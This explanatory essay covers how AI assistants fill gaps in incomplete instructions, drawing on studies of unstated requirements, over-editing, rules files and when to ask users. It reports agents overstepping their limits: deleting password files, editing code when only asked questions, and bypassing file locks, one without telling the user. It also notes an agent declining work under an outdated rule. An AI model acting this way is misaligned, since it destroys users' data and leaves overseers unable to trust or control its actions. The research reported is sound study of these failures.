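Optimizing an incomplete score can help at first. If the assistant began with half an hour each on checking and presentation and two hours on records, the user's utility would be −0.69. Spending one hour on each of the three would raise it to 0, and optimizing the score further would then lower it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated content recommendation system that optimized advertising revenue and engagement but not diversity or community well-being, where overall utility rose briefly and then fell.

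### Protecting what the list leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, which can be combined. One is to leave unchanged everything the score omits. If the assistant must spend exactly one hour on records, then any rise in the stated score raises true utility by the same amount. This is difficult because the system has to protect attributes that nobody has named.

A user can approximate a complete list of instructions with a broad restriction, such as "do not remove any record unless I have asked you to". In a survey with 100 responses that lack ages, the assistant would then keep all 100, even if they turned out to be test entries.

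The other remedy is to update the score as the work proceeds. At each step, the person names the attributes they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much an attribute matters by its sensitivity, which is roughly how much utility the person gains by devoting a little more of the limited resources to it. In the example, the sensitivity of each task is one divided by the hours already spent on it. With half an hour each on checking and presentation and two hours on records, the sensitivity is 2 for checking and presentation and 0.5 for records, so the user is right to name the first two. With 1.2 hours each on checking and presentation and 0.6 hours on records, the sensitivity is about 0.83 for checking and presentation and 1.67 for records, so the user should add records to the list.

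Updating the score guarantees an improvement only if the system changes things slowly compared with how often the person makes updates. The system must also be efficient, meaning it reduces an attribute the score omits only when doing so helps one the score includes. Without that assumption, a system could do great damage for a tiny gain, and the only way to avoid that risk is to switch it off immediately.

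At each step, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system shifts resources between them. This repeats until all the sensitivities are equal. If the person updates the score and the system keeps everything else fixed, the process leads to the best achievable outcome.

Updating the list also requires the person to see what is happening to the attributes they left out. In the model, the human observes the whole state of the world at every step, but a user who sees only a polished report has no reason to add record-keeping to the list. The assistant would have to show them that records are missing or ask whether they mind.

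### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem concerns a system that keeps raising its score toward the maximum. An assistant that stops after a reasonable effort may never reach the point where further gains in its score harm the user. In the example, if the assistant stopped at 1.25, 1.25 and 0.5 hours, the user would lose only 0.25.

Some omitted attributes also cannot fall far enough to matter much. If the tool automatically logged every change to the data, record-keeping could not drop below a certain level, however little time the assistant spent on it. Other attributes hardly compete with the stated goals. For example, adding a column of response counts to the survey table takes almost no time away from calculating the means.

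The compactness condition also depends on the shape of the user's preferences. Suppose the user's utility is *a* + *b* + *c*, so that an hour on any task is worth the same as an hour on any other. Moving time from record-keeping to checking would then leave the total at 3. The condition fails because one attribute can rise without limit while another falls by the same amount, with no change in the total.

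Most importantly, the assistant may follow more than the written instructions. An assistant with sensible defaults might record its changes without being asked. In the model's terms, its score would then include more than the user's list. The theorem would still apply if the score left out something the user cared about and the assistant optimized the score hard enough, but the user could not tell what was missing by reading their instructions.

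Deleting the survey rows was a different kind of failure because the assistant was following a common practice where the request gave no rule, rather than sacrificing those customers to raise a score. It would have made the same mistake without optimization pressure. Whether an ordinary gap in the instructions does harm depends on what the assistant does by default.

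## What assistants do where the instructions are silent

When a request leaves something out, an assistant often does what the user would have wanted anyway, but less reliably than when the user asks for it. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens when assistants explain code, advise on trips and write product descriptions.

The researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each task, 60 in all. About a third came from prompts that companies and developers had published. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, suggested the rest, either by listing what could go wrong or by analyzing smaller models' mistakes. The researchers kept the suggestions that at least one of three annotators considered important.

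Each test prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten. The researchers rotated the selection so they could compare results for the same requirement when it was stated and when it was omitted. A validator then judged whether each answer met each requirement. Some validators were short programs, and others were language models following a written plan. The language models agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

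The main test used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average and by 93.1 points at most.

| Kind of requirement | Share that models met reliably when the prompt left it out |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' own prompts | 65.2% |
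| All requirements | 41.1% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

Models did well on format, such as opening with a summary, probably because those habits suit almost any task and companies train models to have them. They did worst on conditional requirements, such as warning a traveler about bad weather. Even the 22.9% is an overestimate, because the validators counted a conditional requirement as met whenever its condition did not arise.

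Only 14.3% of the requirements that developers had written in published prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set. A rule about missing ages is also conditional, so the survey user has left out the kind of requirement that models are least likely to guess.

A default can also change without warning. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim. But stating every requirement can make a model miss more of them. Models met 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt stated 19 of them.

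These models are all out of date, and newer ones probably guess better. In the study, o3-mini, which reasons before answering, met more unstated requirements than Llama. The 60 requirements were also ones that users might plausibly have, rather than the wishes of real users.

### Why running the request again may not help

Two later studies tested whether models show any sign that a request is incomplete. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) took factual questions and removed the words that identified their subject. Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. They answered the rest, and about half of those answers were wrong.

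Running a request several times and comparing the results can miss gaps in the instructions, because an assistant may fill a gap the same way each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on programming tasks. Incomplete descriptions made the programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But in one set of short Python problems, all ten programs a model wrote for the same incomplete description behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases. If an assistant always drops incomplete rows, the survey user could run the request ten times and get 8.0 for the North every time.

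### Existing code fills the gaps

Coding agents usually work on projects that already contain code, and they treat that code as a guide. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a task lookup feature to a small web application for managing tasks and projects. Two agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models and two on OpenAI's GPT models. Each trial left the agent to choose between two implementations that would pass the same tests, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text.

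When the application contained no examples to copy, the agents all had the same default for each of six such choices, and they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. Each default was the most direct way to write the code. When all the existing features did the opposite, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs.

The location of the examples mattered more than their number. The application had three files for tasks and three for projects, and the new feature concerned tasks.

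| Files using the alternative implementation | Agents that adopted it when these were task files | Agents that adopted it when these were project files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

In 45 runs, one of the Claude agents found an ID format in the project files that differed from the one in the task files. In 22 of those runs, it explicitly discussed the conflict in its working record before following the task files. An agent that has noticed such a choice could mention it to the user.

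The agents were asked to follow the conventions of the existing code, so these figures do not show how much they would copy it without that instruction. The agents also favored nearby code in four open-source projects, matching it in all 945 working implementations of error handling that the researchers could classify and in 85% of 417 implementations of a different choice.

An explicit rule can override the existing code. For two of the choices and two of the agents, the researchers made every existing example contradict the version they wanted. The agents produced that version in none of 60 runs without guidance, in 38 of 60 with a code sample that showed it, and in 59 of 60 with a written rule that said it took priority over the existing code. Such rules worked equally well in the request and in a rules file. In the open-source projects, a rule raised the number of successful runs from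 0 to 117 out of 120.

These agents could therefore follow an instruction about a choice, once somebody knew to write one. The experiments covered only coding conventions, but something similar could happen in the survey. If last year's script in the same folder drops incomplete rows, an agent may copy that step, even if nobody decided it was right.

### Edits that the task did not need

Agents also change more than the task requires, although the size of a change is a poor measure of this. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers who had solved the same 500 Python tasks. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which many users would welcome.

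To find out which edits were needed, the researchers examined 7,660 successful patches, or sets of changes, from 18 models. They divided each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, then undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. A patch with nine needed blocks out of ten would score 0.9.

On the Python tasks, about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' patches. On a set of longer tasks in several languages, the figures were 20% for agents and 22% for developers.

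Whether agents make fewer unnecessary edits than developers depends on how usefulness is measured. A block can be useful even if no test covers it. When Goel and colleagues used a second check to identify such blocks, the result for the Python tasks reversed, and agents scored 4.5 points worse than developers. But the second check gives developers an advantage because it uses the developer's patch as the standard for useful behavior.

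Of the unneeded blocks of code that the researchers could test, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on inputs similar to those in the task. Each of these changes is a small decision that the user did not ask for and may not see.

Clearing away debugging leftovers would remove very little of this unneeded code, because agents wrote 83% of it while building the fix itself. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the Python tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

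The researchers also asked models to justify every edit and drop any they could not defend. About two thirds of the code the models dropped was unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. An agent's review of its own edits can therefore help, but it isn't enough. The researchers also tested automatic pruning, which undoes any block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests require. In the patches where they could use it, pruning removed 67.3% of the unneeded code. But more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and about 11% of the pruned patches no longer passed the task's tests.

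Over-editing can come from misreading the request. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) studied repairs to functions that were already nearly correct. Models often replaced the way a function processed its data, added defensive checks or changed the form of its output. These changes can be sensible when someone wants robust new code, but the task was a small repair. Telling the models to preserve the original code helped.

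### Actions that nobody requested

An unneeded edit usually stays within the file the user wanted changed, but agents sometimes go further and delete other files, alter settings or use someone else's account. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data without explicit or implicit authorization in the request.

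In one test scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two project documents, two junk files and an old settings file with the only copy of some passwords. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Of the four agents the researchers tested, three deleted the passwords.

The benchmark has 500 such scenarios. The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action, for three models tested inside four coding products.

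| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The product made more difference than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as asking before it continues. It also completed slightly more tasks than the other products, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. Someone who configures an assistant may therefore gain more from changing when it stops to ask than from changing the model.

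These rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one. The automatic judge also raised some false alarms. A person who rechecked 50 runs confirmed 76% of the judge's positive verdicts, and all the errors came from one of the 24 scenario types.

Telling the agent what it may touch seems to help, but how much is unclear. In 76 paired scenarios, removing the statement of permitted scope raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM 4.6 in Claude Code. In the full benchmark, which also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points.

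In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead started from 100 recorded sessions of real coding work. They cut each session partway through and had a second model continue it in the role of the user. They did this with three models and three situations, for a total of 900 audits, and judged only what the agent did after the cut.

In one situation, the simulated user asked only questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek answered, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

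These figures probably overstate the problem. A human annotator agreed with the judge on only seven of ten such cases. They disagreed because the judge counted edits to comments and documents, which the annotator considered immaterial. About 70% of all 900 audits received the lowest possible score for overreach.

When a file they needed was locked, the agents tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, depending on the model, and one agent removed it without telling the user. An agent could reasonably assume the lock was a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project rule against editing locked files. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra no longer tried to get around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. Most of this behavior therefore came from a gap in the instructions that one sentence could close, but someone had to anticipate locked files to write it.

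### Changes of meaning in edited text

Some evidence suggests that assistants also make unrequested changes to writing, where researchers can't rerun a program to see what an edit did, as they can in coding studies. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only the grammar.

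They then converted each version into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how far the revision had moved from the draft. The models' revisions moved further than the students' did, and mostly in the same direction, even when the instruction was to make minimal edits. In one grammar edit, a student had concluded that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars, and the model removed that word and added a clause about reaping the cars' advantages.

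Part of the shift may come from the study's design. The experts commented on content as well as wording, so a model asked to correct only grammar also received suggestions for deeper changes. The measure can also be affected by changes of style. The example about America is harder to explain in these ways, because the edit changed the student's claim.

Small edits of this kind are easy to miss. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit the original but not the revision. A user who asked for smoother prose and received a clean copy would have little reason to check that number.

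### When principles conflict or say nothing

Defaults come partly from training, in which annotators judge pairs of answers. Buyl and colleagues distinguish three cases, depending on how the written principles apply to a pair:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either.

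Suppose an annotator is comparing two answers to a medical question, one that recommends an aspirin and one that recommends seeing a doctor. A principle of being helpful may favor the first, while a principle of referring people to experts favors the second. The annotator has to decide which principle matters more, and the label does not record the reason.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public sets of paired answers, using GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Even when the principles agreed, human annotators chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in a dataset from Anthropic and 14.4% in one from Peking University.

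The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the annotators may have been applying sensible standards that were not among the 21. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle required.

Buyl and colleagues infer an annotator's priorities from the cases where principles conflict. They give each principle *c* a weight *w*_c, similar to a chess player's rating. When principles *c* and *d* conflict, the estimated chance that the annotator sides with *c* is 1/(1 + e^−(*w*_c − *w*_d)). Equal weights give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

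They then compared how people and models ranked the principles. On the Anthropic data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 36.6% of pairs of principles differently from the human annotators, and DeepSeek-V3 ordered 52.8% differently. Two models that the researchers had trained to score answers, using those annotators' choices, came closer, at 14.3% and 20.5%. The commercial models also learned from other data, so a different ranking is not necessarily a fault, but it does mean that a user cannot predict a model's defaults from a list of principles alone.

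Razeghi (2026) concludes in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that anyone who wants to know an assistant's defaults has to give it incomplete requests and observe what it does. A model may respond to such a request by asking a question, giving a tentative answer or refusing, and its principles may permit all three. A dataset of ready-made answers cannot show how often the model does each.

### The case for leaving most defaults alone

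Much of this evidence also supports letting assistants fill gaps on their own. For a task with 20 requirements, the figure from Yang and colleagues implies that a model would reliably meet about eight without being told. They also removed requirements from long Llama 3.3 prompts when the model did as well without them. The prompts became more than 40% shorter, and accuracy rose by 3.8%.

Some unrequested work is useful. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small bugs into code that agents had patched. The tests the agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests for the same files caught 45.6%. A user who had to approve every extra test might well end up with fewer tests and worse software.

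Listing every choice would also make the important ones harder to find. Suppose an assistant makes 40 discretionary choices during a job, and the user would have made all but three of them the same way. The user would have to search a list of 40 entries to find those three. People who see many such lists will probably stop reading them carefully.

However, a high average success rate gives little information about the choices that go wrong. The models Yang and colleagues tested did best on format, where users can easily see a mistake, and worst on requirements that depend on circumstances. In the survey example, the assistant can safely choose the column widths, but it should be much more careful about how it handles the missing ages, because the finished table would not show that it had made a choice.

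## Adding a rule after each failure

People often correct an assistant's defaults one at a time, writing a standing rule when they notice something they dislike. This works for failures that are common and easy to see, but people may never write a rule for a failure that is rare or hidden.

A simple model illustrates the delay. Suppose a behavior occurs in a fraction *p* of tasks, and the user notices a fraction *q* of its occurrences. If tasks are independent, the user will, on average, take 1/(*pq*) tasks to notice the behavior and miss 1/*q* − 1 occurrences before then. The figures below are invented.

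| Behavior occurs in | User notices it | Average tasks until first notice | Earlier occurrences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks | 1 time in 4 | 20 | 3 |
| 2% of tasks | 1 time in 4 | 200 | 3 |
| 2% of tasks | 1 time in 100 | 5,000 | 99 |

Someone who gives an assistant five tasks every working day reaches 200 tasks in eight weeks. In the second case, there is a 37% chance that they still haven't noticed the behavior by then.

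The model is also optimistic because it assumes that all occurrences are equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that a user notices 50% of the occurrences of half of an assistant's unwanted behaviors and never notices the other behaviors. If all the behaviors are equally common, the user still notices a quarter of occurrences overall, but half of the behaviors, which could easily include deleting survey rows, never get a rule.

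### What users correct

Users of coding agents correct them often. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share logs of their work on public projects. The sessions contain more than 229,000 user prompts. A language model sorted users' replies to the agents and identified three kinds of pushback:

- **Correction:** the user supplies missing information or changes the direction of the work.
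- **Rejection:** the user refuses the work or asks the agent to undo it.
- **Failure report:** the user tells the agent that the result does not work.

In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

Pushback does not always mean that the agent made a mistake, because the researchers also counted users who changed their minds partway through. The labels are rough too, since in a test on 100 prompts the model agreed with human annotators 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback and 67% of the time about which kind. The data may also miss sessions in which users abandoned the agent's work.

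These figures include only what users noticed. Work on user interfaces, where faults are often visible on screen, had a pushback rate of 74%, tied for the highest among the 20 topics the researchers identified. Security flaws are much harder to see. When agents wrote nearly all the code, it contained 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all of it, yet users pushed back at about the same rate in both cases. People may use agents for different kinds of code, so the comparison is only suggestive.

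Users also seem more likely to object when an agent shows them a choice before acting on it. Presenting a finished plan accounted for 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions.

### What people put in rules files

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, examined 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects and surveyed 99 developers. About half of the rules concerned coding practices, such as how to name things, or workflow, such as running tests before saving changes. The surveyed developers rated rules about a system's overall architecture most important, but these made up only 2.7% of the rules. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers write more rules about formatting and workflow because problems with them are frequent and visible.

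Their survey is the source of the figure that 78% of developers edit rules to correct AI errors. Developers could choose several reasons for changing rules, and 77 of the 99 chose correction. The 78% is therefore a share of developers, not of edits. Among 511 changes in the projects' histories that had a clear reason, only 32, or 6%, corrected an error. Another 56% extended the rules to new parts of a project or added background information.

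Both results can be true, since a developer may correct errors occasionally and make other changes every week. The researchers also suspect that frustrating errors are easier to remember. The figure from the change history could be too low, because about two thirds of the changes had no clear reason on record. When developers corrected an error, they usually added a new rule instead of editing an old one.

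Rules do seem to help. For 160 new or revised rules, the researchers compared up to five commits (sets of saved changes) before and after each rule change. The average share of work that followed the rule rose from 49% to 72%. The study had no comparison group, and some of the increase may have come from developers fixing the relevant code when they changed the rule.

### Why rules files grow

People add rules much more readily than they remove them. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 code repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

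About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after.

Chakrabarti attributes the growth to forgetting. The person who adds a rule knows why it is there, but once people forget the reason, nobody can tell whether the rule is safe to remove. Testing one rule at a time can mislead, because if two rules prevent the same failure, removing either one seems harmless, but removing both brings the failure back. A complete test would cover every combination of rules, and 39 rules have 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations. Someone who knows the reason for a rule only has to check whether that reason still holds.

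The histories fit this explanation. An instruction's chance of being deleted halved about every three commits, whereas it should have risen with age if people mainly deleted rules that had gone out of date. Authors also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's.

If instructions become less likely to be deleted as they age, a file can grow forever. Let *h*(*a*) be the chance that someone deletes an instruction at age *a*. The share of instructions that survives indefinitely is then (1 − *h*(0)) × (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) and so on. When *h* keeps shrinking by a constant factor, this share stays above zero. Chakrabarti estimates it at 74.5%, excluding wholesale rewrites. A file that gained four instructions with each commit would therefore permanently keep about three of every four.

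In one experiment, recording reasons stopped most of this growth. Models built a list of instructions for a writing task by trial and error, learning only that answers had failed some hidden requirement. In one version, they could attach comments explaining the failure behind each instruction and whether the instruction had worked. The model that wrote the answers never saw these comments. After 51 rounds, lists without comments were 211% longer than the reference list, while lists with comments were 1.4% longer. Answers met 44% of the hidden requirements in both versions.

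The content of the comments mattered. In a shorter experiment, comments from unrelated tasks also kept the lists short, but the share of requirements the answers met was about five percentage points lower. Without the real reasons, the models apparently removed instructions they still needed.

A small test on real rules files was also encouraging. When a model pruned the files using reconstructed reasons, agents met 44.2% of the requirements tested, compared with 42.1% with the original files and 37.6% with files pruned without reasons.

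### Rules that outlast the problem

Users can also retest a recorded failure later. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 failures by agents that maintained a personal collection of notes and scripts, then replayed five of the failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, running each task three times with its fix and three times without.

| Failure | Without the fix | With the fix |
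|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in documentation | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 2 completed runs |
| Quoted a decision that a later one had reversed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a forbidden dash in a letter | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ran a command that erased unsaved notes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Three of the five failures did not recur in replays without their fixes. This suggests that some rules prevent mistakes that newer models no longer make, but the evidence is weak. Only the reversed-decision case tested a written rule by removing it. The original failures also happened with different models, and the replays may have missed whatever triggered them.

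In the fifth case, an old rule interfered with new work. The agent declined the task because the rule required it to question inessential work when a deadline was near, and the replay made past deadlines look imminent. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated this case on the older Sonnet 4.5, which did the task but overestimated the time in two of three runs with the written rule against overestimating, and in two of three without it.

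The fix for outdated counts was a program that rejected any commit with a wrong count and showed the agent what to correct. A program like this can enforce a rule even when a model overlooks it.

### How many rules a model can follow

The longer the list, the more rules a model can break, as Yang and colleagues found when they stated nearly every requirement in a prompt. Studies from 2026 differ on the number of rules at which models break down, from three or fewer to about 80, largely because they measure different things.

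Results depend partly on whether researchers count each rule followed or only answers that follow every rule. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with up to 12 rules, such as using an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. With eight rules, the models followed 41% of them on average, but only 5.7% of answers followed all eight. For 12 of the models, the chance of following every rule fell below half at three rules or fewer. For the best model, GPT-5.5, it fell below half at seven.

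Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so each added rule makes a model less likely to follow all of them. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 10 of 10 rules about 60% of the time, and all 39 of 39 rules only 14% of the time.

Researchers also choose different thresholds for a breakdown. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules and reported when they stopped producing any perfect answers. All five had stopped by 80 rules, whatever format the rules were in. A user who needs every rule to hold would have problems with far fewer rules.

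Models can follow more rules when the rules are easier. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, on rules for replacing certain words in a meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced.

Some lists also contain rules that contradict each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random. The models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but when given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Part of the decline came from contradictory pairs, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150.

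Anand and Chattaraj then had a model regroup the list, merge overlapping instructions and mark which should take priority when they conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's rate of following the instructions by 11 percentage points but made no reliable difference for Sonnet.

The scoring method also affects how many answers pass. Kutomanov describes an earlier study of answers to ten instructions in which a model acting as judge passed 66% of the answers and a program passed 21%.

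None of these counts is a safe limit for a rules file. The tests apply every rule to the same short answer, but most rules in a file are irrelevant to a given task, and newer models may handle more. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions that found that file length had no significant effect on how well agents followed instructions. The number of rules that apply at once probably matters more than the length of the file.

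### Carrying a correction to new tasks

A rule may not change what a model does, even when it applies and is in the model's context. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this using one person's history of correcting coding agents. It tested six models on 19 tasks with 29 checks of that person's preferences, which the requests did not state.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
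|---|---|
| Nothing about the preferences | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory tool | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Their system, TellOnce, tries to turn a single correction into a lasting rule with a check:

1. A model decides whether the correction should apply beyond the current task, then identifies the behavior the user wants, where it applies and any exceptions.
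2. It compares the result with existing rules and revises or replaces them if necessary.
3. Where possible, it writes a check, which may be a program or a set of criteria for another model. The system tests the check on examples before using it.
4. In later tasks, the system gives the agent the relevant rules, checks its work and asks for a revision if it finds a violation.

Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce with simulated users who corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks. The agent then did new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, TellOnce helped considerably, but violations remained common. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 34.7% of rounds had at least one violation, compared with 73.6% for the best competing system. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68.8% and 88.1%.

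The tasks in this test were new, but the preferences came from the same user profiles as the earlier corrections. The main results do not show separately how the agent handled preferences that nobody had corrected. TellOnce also bases each rule on the user's own words, which guards against invented preferences but makes it hard to predict ones the user has not mentioned. If the survey user says to keep customers whose ages are missing, TellOnce could apply that to next quarter's survey, but it would have no basis for a rule about removing duplicate responses.

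In the closest test of wider learning, the agent received general feedback on 60 coding tasks. The researchers then scored its first attempts at 49 other tasks, before the simulated user gave any new feedback. With TellOnce, the average score rose from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains are small, and it is unclear whether the agents avoided new kinds of failure or only familiar ones.

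In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log, each check stopped the pattern it covered, but other forms of the same problem continued. After the researcher added a check for files that should change together, agents left outdated counts in the documentation. The researcher then added a check for those counts, and later a fix for references to scripts that no longer existed. Two audits after that found 38 more outdated statements.

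### A procedure for adding and retiring a rule

The evidence supports writing fewer, better-documented rules and testing them. In the survey example, suppose the user has discovered that the assistant dropped the 100 customers without ages. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Decide whether the correction should last.** If it concerns only this survey, the user can correct the assistant in the conversation and leave the rules file alone.
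2. **Write the rule around its purpose.** "Keep every customer who gave a score, even if other answers are missing" also covers customers who left out their gender or postcode. A rule about ages would not. The user should add known exceptions, such as test entries.
3. **Limit where it applies.** The rule belongs with the instructions for customer surveys. In a file for all data work, it could interfere with an analysis that needs ages.
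4. **Look for overlapping rules.** An older instruction to "use complete records only" would contradict the new one. The user should change or remove it instead of hoping that the assistant will choose correctly.
5. **Record the reason.** A short note can give the date, the model and the failure: "The assistant dropped 100 customers without ages, which put the North ahead of the South." The note can go in a separate file if the user does not want the assistant to read it with every task.
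6. **Add a check if possible.** A short program can compare the number of scored responses before and after cleaning, then stop the report if any are missing without an explanation. This would also catch customers dropped for reasons the user has not thought of.
7. **Test the rule.** The user can repeat the original task several times with and without it, then try a case with a different missing answer and one with real test entries. If the rule makes no difference, the user should rewrite it or rely on the check.
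8. **Test it again after a change of model.** The user can remove the rule from a copy of the project and repeat the task that led to it. If the failure does not return, the rule may no longer be necessary.

A few successful runs are weak evidence for retiring a rule. If the failure still occurs in 20% of runs, the user has a 51% chance of seeing no failures in three runs and about a 4% chance in 14. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs on Sonnet 5.5 took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, so more runs need not be slow or expensive. If a failure would do serious harm, keeping an unnecessary rule is usually better than removing one that still works. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve any automated deletions and that safety rules be excluded from the process.

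## Choosing what to ask the user

An assistant can ask the user about a choice before making it, instead of waiting for a complaint. But it makes far too many choices to ask about them all, so it needs a way to find the few worth asking about. Decision theory offers a measure called the value of information, which is how much better a decision will turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learns some fact first.

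Suppose the survey assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that keeping the 100 customers without ages is right. A right choice gives the user 10 points, a wrong one gives 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. If the assistant acts without asking, it should keep the customers, which gives the user 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. If it asks and the user knows the answer, it will choose correctly, and the user will get 10 − 1 = 9 points. The information adds 3 points on average and the question subtracts 1, so asking is better by 2 points.

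More generally, suppose the assistant's best guess has probability *p* of being right, a right choice is worth *G* to the user, and the inconvenience of a question is *c*. Asking then gains the user (1 − *p*)*G* − *c*. In the example, asking is worthwhile only if the assistant is less than 90% sure. Column widths are rarely worth asking about. If the right widths are worth half a point, the user's answer is worth only 0.25 points even when the assistant has just a 50% chance of guessing them, and the inconvenience of a question is far greater than that.

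### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers only the possibilities the assistant has considered. If it routinely deletes incomplete rows without considering that it could keep them, it is treating deletion as certain to be right. It would therefore calculate the value of asking as (1 − 1) × 10 = 0, even though there is a 70% chance that deletion is wrong. Better probability estimates would not help, because the assistant does not recognize that there is a choice.

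The calculation also assumes the user has a settled answer. Someone who has never thought about missing ages may say "just use complete records" and regret it after seeing the result. The table shows how the value of asking falls as answers become less reliable, assuming the assistant makes the best use of each answer.

| Chance that the user's answer is right | Value of asking, after its cost | Gain over acting now |
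|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 2 |
| 90% | 8 | 1 |
| 80% | 7 | 0 |
| 50% to 70% | 6 | −1 |

At 70% or below, following the user's answer works no better than following the assistant's own guess, so the question only wastes the user's time. Some preferences form only when a person sees a result, so asking about a general rule will not reveal them.

### Asking where a mistake would cost most

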